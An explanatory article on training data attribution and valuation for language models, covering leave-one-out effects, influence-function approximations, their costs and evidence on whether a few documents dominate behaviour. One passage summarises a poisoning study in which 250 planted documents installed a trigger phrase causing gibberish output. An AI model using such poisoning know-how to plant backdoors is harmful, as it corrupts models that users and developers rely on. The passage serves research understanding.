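# Valuing and Governing Training Data When a Few Documents Dominate a Model's Behavior

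## What does it mean for a document to contribute to a model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities and habits come mostly from the documents its developers trained it on, such as web pages, books, computer code and chat transcripts. Training data attribution is the study of how much each document contributed to what the trained model does. Data valuation, a related field, tries to quantify how useful each document was. Both now matter outside research because developers have to choose documents, writers and publishers want payment for theirs, and legislators want to know what models were trained on. Some experiments suggest that a small share of the documents has an outsized effect on a model's behavior, in which case it would be worth identifying them. But "contribute" has several meanings, and a document can contribute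 a lot in one sense and little in another.

### How a model learns from documents

Before training, software splits each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. For example, suppose "Warsaw" is one token in the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". The loss at that token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 3.0 if the model gave it a probability of 0.05. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss slightly. Each document contributes a set of small adjustments to parameters that every other document also adjusts, which makes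 its contribution hard to isolate.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Researchers often measure a document's effect on an answer as a change in that sum. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that an increase of 1 multiplies the probability of the entire answer by e, or about 2.7.

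Developers train models in stages. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents every stage for six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Midtraining continued the same next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents, reasoning and records of software agents at work. In post-training, the model acted in simulated environments, a verifier scored the outcomes, and training favored whatever had succeeded. A last round used demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining text were synthetic, so a document's author may itself be a model.

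The boundaries between the stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than the first and longer than the second. For Olmo 3, an open model family, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, accounts for about 0.7% of the tokens. The same data can also have a different effect at a different stage, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out, so a document's contribution depends on the stage at which it is used as well as on its content.

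### Leaving one document out

Under the most direct definition, the contribution of a document z is the difference between a model trained on the full set of documents D and one trained on D without z.

To turn the difference into a number, one needs a utility function: a rule V that takes a set of documents and returns a score for the model trained on it. The score might be the share of test questions the model gets right, or its loss on unseen text with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. The leave-one-out effect is then

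LOO(z) = V(D) − V(D∖{z}),

where D∖{z} means everything in D except z. This is the form in which *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) presents it. A positive result means the document helped. A negative one means the model would have done better without it.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, stress that the value of a piece of data depends on the learning algorithm, the performance score and the rest of the training set. Their example is a set of 1,000 patients' medical histories. If the goal changes from predicting heart disease to predicting the age at which it begins, the value of a given patient's record should change too.

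The definition is simple but hard to apply, first because it requires a new training run for every document. Two runs on identical data also differ by chance, so each comparison must be repeated. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the true effects of 50 sequences from a small training set of 1,024. Each of 50 random starting points had one run on the full set and 50 runs that each omitted one sequence. For large models, researchers therefore use influence functions, which estimate the leave-one-out effect from gradients without retraining.

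Redundancy is a deeper problem, because more computing power does not remove it. If two documents state the same fact equally well, deleting either one changes nothing, and both score zero. Delete both and the fact may be gone. (The Shapley value, which averages a document's added utility over all the orders in which documents could arrive, is one response to this.)

Removing every document that states a fact also doesn't establish which documents contributed to a model's knowledge of it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that carried a chosen property. For one grammatical pattern, the use of words like "anymore" that depend on a negation, filtering cut accuracy from 86% to 54%. For facts, they removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a pair such as Warsaw and Poland,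 along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on the facts that the corpus supported fell by only 3.7 percentage points, from an already low 18.8%. The filters surely missed some sentences, but the small drop suggests that a model can get a fact right with the help of text that never states it.

### Contribution to what?

Suppose a training set contains two documents of interest. One is a leaflet that gives the safe daily dose of a medicine. The other is a transcript in which a pharmacist, faced with a question she cannot answer, declines to guess. The developers test the model on two questions. The leaflet answers the first. No document answers the second, so the right reply is to admit ignorance. Let the utility be the log-probability of the right reply, and suppose that retraining gives these invented results:

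| Training set | Known medicine | Unknown medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Both documents | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Without the leaflet | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Without the transcript | −0.9 | −2.5 |

On the first question, the leaflet's leave-one-out effect is −1.0 − (−4.0) = 3.0, which makes the right reply about twenty times as likely. The transcript's effect is −0.1, because it makes the model slightly too hesitant. On the second question, the leaflet scores −0.1 and the transcript 2.0. Summed over both questions, the leaflet leads by 2.9 to 1.9. But if users ask about unknown medicines three times as often, and the utility function counts that question three times, the transcript leads by 5.9 to 2.7, even though the documents and the models are the same.

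The leaflet contributes to a capability, while the transcript contributes to a disposition. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity, its term for a disposition, as what the system tends to do. One of the paper's 28 propensities is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering like an expert without the necessary information. The pharmacist's transcript works against this habit, but a utility function made only of exam questions with known answers would rate the transcript as useless or mildly harmful.

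Real data behave in the same way. The filtered models of Sindlinger and colleagues sometimes got a fact right that the full model had got wrong. They attribute this to interference between answers, since "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic once it was removed from the training text. Ghorbani and Zou valued health records from 22 British centers for three separate prediction tasks. The records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. That value applies only to this task and this model, and does not measure the general quality of the center's data.

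### Effect, value, price and entitlement

The leaflet and the transcript show the difference between a document's *effect* on one answer, which is the change in that answer's probability, and its *value*, which is the change in overall performance on whatever the utility function covers. The field's terms do not always distinguish the two. *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses "data valuation" and "data attribution" as synonyms.

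*Price* is what a buyer pays. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) documents deals from 2020 to 2025 and finds five pricing mechanisms, ranging from per-unit licenses to commissions for new material. Some deals reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and most pay the original creators nothing. According to *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026), the payment is often a lump-sum buy-out that leaves the originators with no financial stake in how the buyer uses the data. These deals don't require anyone to measure a document's effect on a model. If the medicine leaflet came from a health ministry that put it in the public domain, its price would be zero, however large its effect.

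*Entitlement* is what an author is owed, by law, by contract or as a matter of fairness. It does not follow from a document's effect on the model. Matlin and colleagues state that showing that data contributed to a model never confers permission to train on that data. Conversely, an author may have a claim over unauthorized copying of a book even if the model would be no different without it.

It is easy to mistake a document's value score for a measure of what its contributor is owed. Ghorbani and Zou introduce their valuation method partly as a way to compensate people for their data, and they call it equitable because it satisfies certain mathematical conditions, such as giving two interchangeable records the same score. Those conditions don't determine who should be paid or how much money a point of accuracy is worth. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) finds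 leave-one-out and Shapley-based scores unsuitable as a direct basis for fair pay, because small choices in the algorithm can change the scores and the buyer may control those choices. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) show in a small model that further training can lower influence-based payments to authors while the model still writes in their style.

### Few in number, few as a share

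"A few documents" can mean a small number or a small fraction, and a small fraction of a training corpus can still be a large number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that 250 planted documents could make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The documents held about 420,000 tokens in total, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For the larger model, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. Producing that many would be a much larger undertaking than writing 250, which one person could do.

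A small fraction of the training data can still be many documents. Grosse and colleagues found that, in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the training sequences they scanned accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence on a given answer. In a scan of 10 million sequences, 1% is 100,000 sequences.

Those percentages also describe one answer at a time, and influence can be concentrated for each answer without being concentrated overall. If 1,000 equally weighted questions each have their own specialist document that supplies half the influence on the answer, each specialist document supplies only 0.05% of the total. A style guide that supplied 1% of the influence on every answer would not rank first for any of them, but it would have twenty times the total influence of any specialist document.

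### Three decisions, three measures

Developers, creators and lawmakers have to decide what to record and disclose about training documents, whom to pay for them, and which ones to include. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that no single form of attribution can serve creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and users, because their goals vary too much and partly conflict.

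Developers have to record documents before knowing their effects, because nobody can later measure the effect of a document that nobody kept track of. They must therefore decide what to record based on what they can observe in advance: where the document came from, who holds the rights, and at which stage and how often training used it. Token counts are easy to report but a poor guide to importance. By that measure, Olmo 3's post-training data would seem negligible, and Souly's 250 documents would be too small a share to notice.

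The right compensation depends on what the creator wants. Wührl and colleagues note that blanket licenses may meet some financial goals without fine-grained attribution. Measuring individual effects may be unnecessary for those goals. A writer who wants to build a reputation as an expert needs her name attached to the particular answers that draw on her work, and a figure for average performance doesn't help with that.

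Whether to include a document is a question about a model that does not exist yet. Text that helped a model learn arithmetic may add little once the model has learned it, while text that was useless early in training may become useful once the model has the prerequisites. Matlin and colleagues therefore define the value of a change in the data relative to the model's current state, the rest of the mixture and the remaining training budget. They also distinguish between removing a document, giving it slightly more weight, and replacing part of the mixture, which a single score tends to blur together. An estimate for one of these interventions cannot be assumed to hold for the others. A developer who has found the documents behind a past success still has to test whether adding more like them would help.

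## How is a document's influence on a large model estimated?

The usual substitute for retraining a model without a document is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. It uses calculus to estimate the effect of a tiny change in the document's weight in training, then extrapolates to full removal. The exact calculation is infeasible for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

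### From a small change in weight to a score

The derivation assumes that training found the best possible parameters. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on document z when the model has parameters θ. The trained parameters θ* minimize the average loss over all n documents. Now give one document z a little extra weight ε, so that training would instead minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to −1/n cancels the document's own term in the average, which amounts to removing it.

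At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes with respect to each parameter) is zero. The extra weight adds ε∇L(z) to the gradient at θ*, so the parameters have to move by some amount Δθ until the total is zero again. For a small move, the gradient of the original average changes by HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Hence HΔθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, and

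Δθ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z).

This shift changes the loss on an answer q by about ∇L(q)ᵀΔθ. With ε = −1/n, the estimated rise in the answer's loss after removing z is

(1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive score means that removing the document would make the answer less likely, so the document supported it. Researchers usually drop the factor 1/n, which is the same for every document.

The document gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in which the loss on the document rises fastest, and training on the document moves the parameters the opposite way. The query gradient ∇L(q) is the corresponding direction for the answer. When the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document also lowers the loss on the answer. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the corpus, which limits how far one document can shift the parameters. The shift is tiny in directions where even a small move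 would sharply raise the loss on other documents, but it can be large in flatter directions.

A model with one parameter shows how good the estimate can be. Suppose the parameter θ is the model's prediction for ten numbers, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each number x. The best θ is the mean, say 5. One of the numbers is 14, so its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing this number will shift θ by −0.9. The mean of the other nine is 4, so the actual shift is −1. For a test value of 3, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.8, and it actually falls by 1.5. The estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size, but this model is a favorable case because its loss is smooth and has a single minimum, and its parameter sits exactly at that minimum.

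### What each shortcut gives up

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. The crudest solution is to ignore the Hessian and score documents by the similarity of their gradients to the query gradient, but this can rank them in the wrong order. For example, a model might have two parameters, with a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and a query gradient of (1, 1). A document with gradient (10, 0) then gets a similarity score of 10, and a document with gradient (0, 1) gets 1. Including the inverse Hessian changes the scores to 0.1 and 1, which reverses the ranking.

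EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues scaled to models with up to 52 billion parameters, approximates the Hessian. It treats each layer of the network separately, so it ignores interactions between layers. It describes each layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, plus a correction. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full block of the Hessian would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while EK-FAC needs about 12 million. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, so they probably missed influence that passes through the attention layers.

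EK-FAC makes the Hessian tractable but still needs the gradient of every candidate document, and full gradients are too large to store. LoGra (Choe and colleagues) and TrackStar (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*) therefore compress them. Both methods multiply each layer's gradient matrix on the left and right by small random matrices, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. The software computes each document's compressed gradient once, stores it and reuses it for every later query. Compression loses detail, and the curvature estimate describes only the compressed space.

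TrackStar adds corrections for documents that score highly whatever the query. It scales every gradient to the same length, because long and irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients. It also reduces the weight of gradient components that all the queries share, such as those from the wording of a question template.

LoRIF compresses the stored gradients further. Suppose a layer's compressed gradient is a 64-by-64 matrix of 4,096 numbers. LoRIF can instead store two lists of 64 numbers whose products approximate the matrix, which takes only 128 numbers. It compresses the curvature in a similar way. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *LoRIF* reports that this cut storage from 1,639 to 81 gibibytes with a small loss of quality. With larger matrices, LoRIF gave better results than LoGra and still used less than half the storage. The largest test used a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8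 million fine-tuning examples, but no pretraining text.

A newer shortcut avoids computing a gradient for most documents. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings that gradient similarity gives on a sample. The encoder scored examples 35 times faster than LoGra on the target model and 18 times faster than LoGra on a smaller stand-in. The method leaves out the inverse Hessian, and its performance drops significantly on kinds of text absent from its training data, which is a serious drawback for a web-scale corpus, where the unexpected documents may be the interesting ones.

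### What a search costs

Grosse and colleagues point out that searching an entire pretraining corpus for the documents behind one answer requires computing a gradient for every sequence, which is about as expensive as pretraining the model. In 2023 they estimated that cost at millions of dollars for models at the time, and a naive search would incur it again for every new question.

Researchers have tried two ways to reduce the computation needed to search a training corpus for influential documents. The first uses keyword overlap to pick 10,000 candidate sequences for each query and computes gradients only for those. This takes little compute, but it misses documents that influence an answer without sharing its words. The second compresses the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compares each document's gradient with all of them in one pass. Each document's gradient can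 then be used for many queries, but the researchers could still search only a fraction of the corpus.

Storing compressed gradients means computing them only once, but it takes a lot of disk space. Chang and colleagues indexed the full corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, 365 million passages with 160 billion tokens, in 87 terabytes. At the same rate, the 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens of the largest K2-Horizon model would need about 8 petabytes.

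*LoRIF* compares the methods on a model with 124 million parameters and about 233,000 training sequences. It judges each method by retraining the model on many subsets of the data and measuring how well the summed scores of the documents in each subset predict the retrained models' outputs. The measure is a rank correlation, so a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Correlation with retraining | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
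|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoGra | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

The times exclude the initial pass over the training data. EK-FAC is slow because it stores only curvature and recomputes the document gradients. It is also the most accurate method in the table, but its correlation of 0.39 is far from 1. That is accurate enough for finding documents worth reading, but not for paying each author a precise share.

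### Causing an answer and containing it

A natural check is to ask about a fact and see whether the top-ranked documents state it. Chang and colleagues did this for about 5,400 facts and compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, yet it put at least one passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. BM25 also had a higher mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across facts of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact. It scored 0.687, and TrackStar scored 0.338.

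The order reversed when the team measured the effect on the model. They trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's top ten passages raised it by an average of 2.11%, and BM25's by 0.83%. In a smaller test with Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for those TrackStar retrieved.

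A passage can contain an answer without doing much to make the model give it. For a query about the native language of a man named Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other passages strengthened general expectations, such as that people with a certain kind of name have a certain nationality. Very common facts may also be saturated, meaning that the model learned them early and the passages that state them produce almost no gradient by the end of training.

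Some of the gap is error, however. For the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, TrackStar ranked a page about a comics podcast first. The one-step test also favors TrackStar, because it measures the effect of a gradient step on the finished model, which is close to what TrackStar computes. It doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had been trained without the passage from the start.

Chang and colleagues found that the gap narrows as models grow and train on more tokens, with more of TrackStar's top passages stating the fact. They also found that a method that does well on a small test may do poorly on a large one. TRAK, an older projection method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it had to pick out the right sentences from among about 300 distractors per fact, but only 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences.

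### A test with known answers

In a study published in November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by training models with and without the sentences that carried a chosen property. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. They then checked whether influence scores computed on the full model would identify the removed sentences.

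The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had up to 356 million parameters. The team trained them on four amounts of text, from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and studied four grammatical patterns and a set of facts. To isolate the property, they ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence ("The boy hurt himself") and on an incorrect version ("The boy hurt herself"). For practical reasons, they ranked only a sample of 5 million sentences, plus the sentences relevant to each fact. K-FAC in their comparison is EK-FAC without its final correction, adapted to compressed gradients.

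For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the last three columns give the percentage of the top ten sentences that came from the removed set:

| Pattern | Accuracy, full and filtered | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1%, 91.3% | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words that depend on negation ("anymore") | 86.0%, 54.0% | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
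| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7%, 44.5% | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives ("himself") | 75.0%, 49.9% | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, but no method got more than 35% for the model trained on the general corpus or 26% for a second model trained on Wikipedia. These rates are still far above chance, since the sentences the team removed for all the facts together made up only 0.6% of the general corpus and 1.2% of Wikipedia.

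The keyword search method BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, as expected for a pattern that consists of a few specific words. It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on everything else, including facts. Comparing correct and incorrect answers puts BM25 at a disadvantage, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Chang and colleagues. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 ends up searching for any sentence about France. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct answer alone, BM25 improved substantially.

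Many of the apparent misses were related to the question. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one half of the pair, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. But 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," which looks more like a fault of the method. The team attributes this to scaling all gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

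The test gave the methods more help than they would usually have, because it needed an incorrect version of each sentence and someone who knew which version was correct. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked much less well for reflexives and for words that depend on negation. The models were also small, and each training run used a single random seed.

### Removing the influential sentences

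If a model can learn a pattern from sentences that lack it, removing those sentences should weaken the model's grasp of the pattern. Dai, Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 grammatical phenomena in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026). They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and scored every sentence with EK-FAC. For each phenomenon, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not directly contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained without them.

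Removing the chosen sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, for every phenomenon in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the chosen ones, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on any other.

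This experiment is stronger evidence than Chang and colleagues' one-step test because it measures what happens when the sentences are absent throughout training. But it tests large groups of sentences, so it doesn't show that the tenth-ranked sentence matters more than the ten-thousandth, and Dai and colleagues say their scores may not predict the size of the effect. The largest losses also tended to occur where the models had barely learned the phenomenon in the first place. The experiment required retraining 270 small models and used most of the study's 5,700 GPU hours, which is why nobody has done the same for a large model.

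### Objections and replies

The derivation assumes that the trained parameters are at a unique minimum of the training loss. Developers of large models stop training before reaching a minimum, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well. The Hessian can then be impossible to invert or have negative curvature in some directions, which makes the formula meaningless. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature (the Gauss-Newton matrix) and add a small constant, the damping term. But Sindlinger and colleagues note that these changes also alter what the score estimates, so it no longer matches the leave-one-out effect.

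Grosse and colleagues accept this and instead interpret the score as an estimate of what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit one document a little better, with a penalty for changing its parameters or its outputs on the training data. This quantity, the proximal Bregman response, is well defined even if training stopped early. But it describes a small change to an existing model, while an author who asks what a book contributed usually wants to know how the model would differ if it had never been trained on the book. Grosse and colleagues leave open how well the two agree, and they expect influence functions to miss large reorganizations inside a network during training.

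Chance differences between training runs make the leave-one-out effect itself noisy, however one estimates it. Even when *LoRIF* averaged a small retraining experiment over 50 starting points, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra. Dai and colleagues reduced the noise by giving each retrained model the same starting parameters and data order as the original. This makes the comparison fair, but the result then describes models with those starting parameters, so they repeated the experiment with five different starting points.

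Influence functions also handle groups of documents poorly. They extrapolate linearly, so they predict the effect of removing several documents by adding up their scores. This makes redundancy a problem here too. If removing either of two redundant pages raises the loss on an answer by 0.1 but removing both raises it by 3, two accurate scores add up to only 0.2. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted repeated sentences from their general corpus before training partly for this reason, but paraphrases are harder to detect. Still, the groups that Dai and colleagues selected by influence did matter when they removed them. The method can therefore find a group worth testing, even though the sum of the scores may badly misstate what the group contributed.

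## Is influence concentrated in a few documents?

A small percentage of the training documents usually accounts for a large part of the influence on a single answer, but even the most influential document tends to have only a slight effect on its own. Whether the same documents influence many different answers seems to depend on the task.

### A heavy tail with no dominant document

In the first large measurement, Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential 1% of training sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence on an answer from their 22-billion-parameter model. If influence were spread evenly, the share would be 1%.

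In a scan of more than 5 million sequences for a model with 52 billion parameters, a power law best fitted the 500 highest influence scores for most queries. Under a power law, doubling the score always cuts the number of sequences above it by the same factor, such as four. Very high scores are rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve, so searching more sequences can keep turning up higher ones.

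The fitted exponents can't be used to calculate how much influence the top ten or top hundred documents have, because Grosse and colleagues are inconsistent about what the exponent α means. In their printed formula, the fraction of sequences with a score above x falls as x^(−α), so the standard deviation is infinite only if α is 2 or less. But they describe it as infinite for three queries with exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57. That would be correct if α were the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one. The two readings imply very different degrees of concentration.

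The range of 12% to 52% is rough too, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. Many sequences may raise or lower an answer's probability more or less at random, with effects that largely cancel out. Counting only positive scores ignores the decreases, which inflates the total and makes the top sequences' share look smaller. Grosse and colleagues therefore suspect that the true concentration is higher.

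A sequence that accounts for a large share of the influence can still have a small effect on the model's answer. An influence score of 1 means adding one more copy of the sequence to the training set would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1, an increase of about 11% in likelihood, were rare. None of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a sequence with a score above 1.

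These scores are small compared with what the model had to learn. An answer's information content is its negative log-probability, measured in nats. If the model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.5, the answer contains about 35 nats, so a document with a score of 0.1 would supply about 0.3% of that. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned the answers they examined from many training examples together.

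One query was an answer in which an AI assistant refused to trade a little harm for more helpfulness. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was about how to design objectives for AI agents, with an influence score of only 0.126. An influential sequence for the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, scored 0.681 but had little in common with the answer beyond the phrase "race to the bottom".

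These were ordinary answers, which many documents in a large corpus support. A behavior such as responding to a planted trigger phrase may depend on far fewer documents, because the rest of the training data contains no examples of it.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the documents behind factual answers with those behind mathematical reasoning. They scored the same 5 million pretraining documents for influence on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, with the reasoning questions covering simple arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the answer's information content.

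The researchers then measured how closely the 5 million scores for one question correlated with those for another. For most pairs of factual questions, the scores were practically uncorrelated, so the model drew on mostly different documents for each fact. Scores for reasoning questions of the same type often did correlate. For example, a document that helped the model find one slope tended to help it find another. Scores mostly did not correlate for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

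The same few documents can recur across many questions of one type. Ruis and colleagues looked through the top 100 documents for each of 20 slope questions and identified those that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. For the larger model, eight such documents appeared 51 times in total, with at least one for every question. For the smaller model, 18 such documents appeared 38 times, across 16 of the questions.

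Individual documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning answers than on factual ones. In the larger model, however, the top documents held a larger share of the positive influence for reasoning questions. For example, if the top documents supply 2 of 10 units of influence for a fact and 1.2 of 4 for a calculation, they have less influence on the calculation but a larger share of the total (30% rather than 20%). Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence on factual answers across more documents. They also warn that the difference may be noise, since the top document for the most concentrated reasoning question was unrelated to it.

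The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model. The figure for the larger model was 30%, probably because its questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% for the smaller model and zero for the larger, even though the sample contained the answers to many of the individual steps.

The search covered only a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, so it may have missed rare documents that were decisive. If the full corpus had a trillion tokens, the 2.5 billion tokens in the sample would be 0.25% of it, and a document that occurred only once would have a 1 in 400 chance of being included. Ruis and colleagues doubt that this explains their reasoning results, because the influential documents were plainly relevant and a model hardly needs rare text to learn to subtract small numbers.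 Their argument is weaker for obscure facts, since influence varied more from one factual question to another, which they think is partly because the sample happened to include the important documents for some questions and not others.

Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by searching all 365 million passages in their model's corpus, but they did not report what share of the influence the top passages held. Their smaller search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences does show how quickly the effect falls with rank. One extra training step on the top sentence raised the probability of the right answer by 1.90% on average. Their averages for the top three, five and ten sentences imply about 1.15% for ranks two and three, 0.85% for ranks four and five, and 0.62% for ranks six to ten. The top sentence had about three times the effect of those ranked six to ten. This is a fairly gentle decline,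 at least for one extra step on a finished model.

### One answer and all answers

How concentrated influence is over all answers depends on how far the top documents for different answers overlap. Suppose a model has 10,000 training documents and users ask it 100 equally important questions. For each question, 100 documents (1% of the total) hold half of the positive influence, and the other 9,900 share the rest equally. The result over all questions could be any of the following:

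| Overlap between the questions' top documents | Share of the top 1% for each question | Share of the top 1% over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has its own 100 documents | 50% | 1% |
| 50 questions share the same 100 documents, and the other 50 each have their own | 50% | about 25% |
| All questions share the same 100 documents | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, every document is a top document for exactly one question, so all of them have the same total influence.

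The factual questions in Ruis and colleagues' study resemble the first case, and the slope questions are closer to the last. Influence could therefore be spread evenly across a corpus for facts and be more concentrated for procedures.

*Small edits, large models* (2026) provides a real example from a training set of only 236 documents, about half of which contained advocates' edits to Wikipedia. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all advocates' edits in each of five training runs that used the documents in different orders. For 90 general questions about the same subjects, only four to six of the top ten were advocates' edits, about what chance would produce. A set this small can't show how large the edits' share of the top documents would be in a web-scale corpus.

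### Newer experiments on open models

Open models allow better measurements because their developers publish the training data and save copies of the model during training. Apparently nobody has yet repeated Grosse and colleagues' calculation of the top 1% share on the complete corpus of such a model. Several experiments from 2026 test parts of the premise, and their results mostly suggest that influence is widely spread.

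*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimates training data's influence without choosing any questions. It defines a sequence's contribution as the amount by which its training update reduced the squared distance between the model's current parameters and its final ones. The team estimated this for models in the open Pythia family, using 1,000 sequences from each interval between saved copies of the model. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, 0–1% of sequences moved the parameters away from their final values during roughly the first half of training, rising to 8–10% near the end. When the team sorted the sequences into five equal groups by how hard the text was to predict, each group accounted for roughly 15% to 25% of the contribution, compared with 20% in an even split.

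Averages over large groups can hide exceptional documents, so this distribution may be less flat than it looks. A typical interval contained about a million sequences, so a sample of 1,000 would probably miss any very rare exceptions. The team also rescaled the scores so that the lowest in each interval counted as zero, which changes the shares. And a sequence can move the parameters toward their final values without much affecting any behavior people care about.

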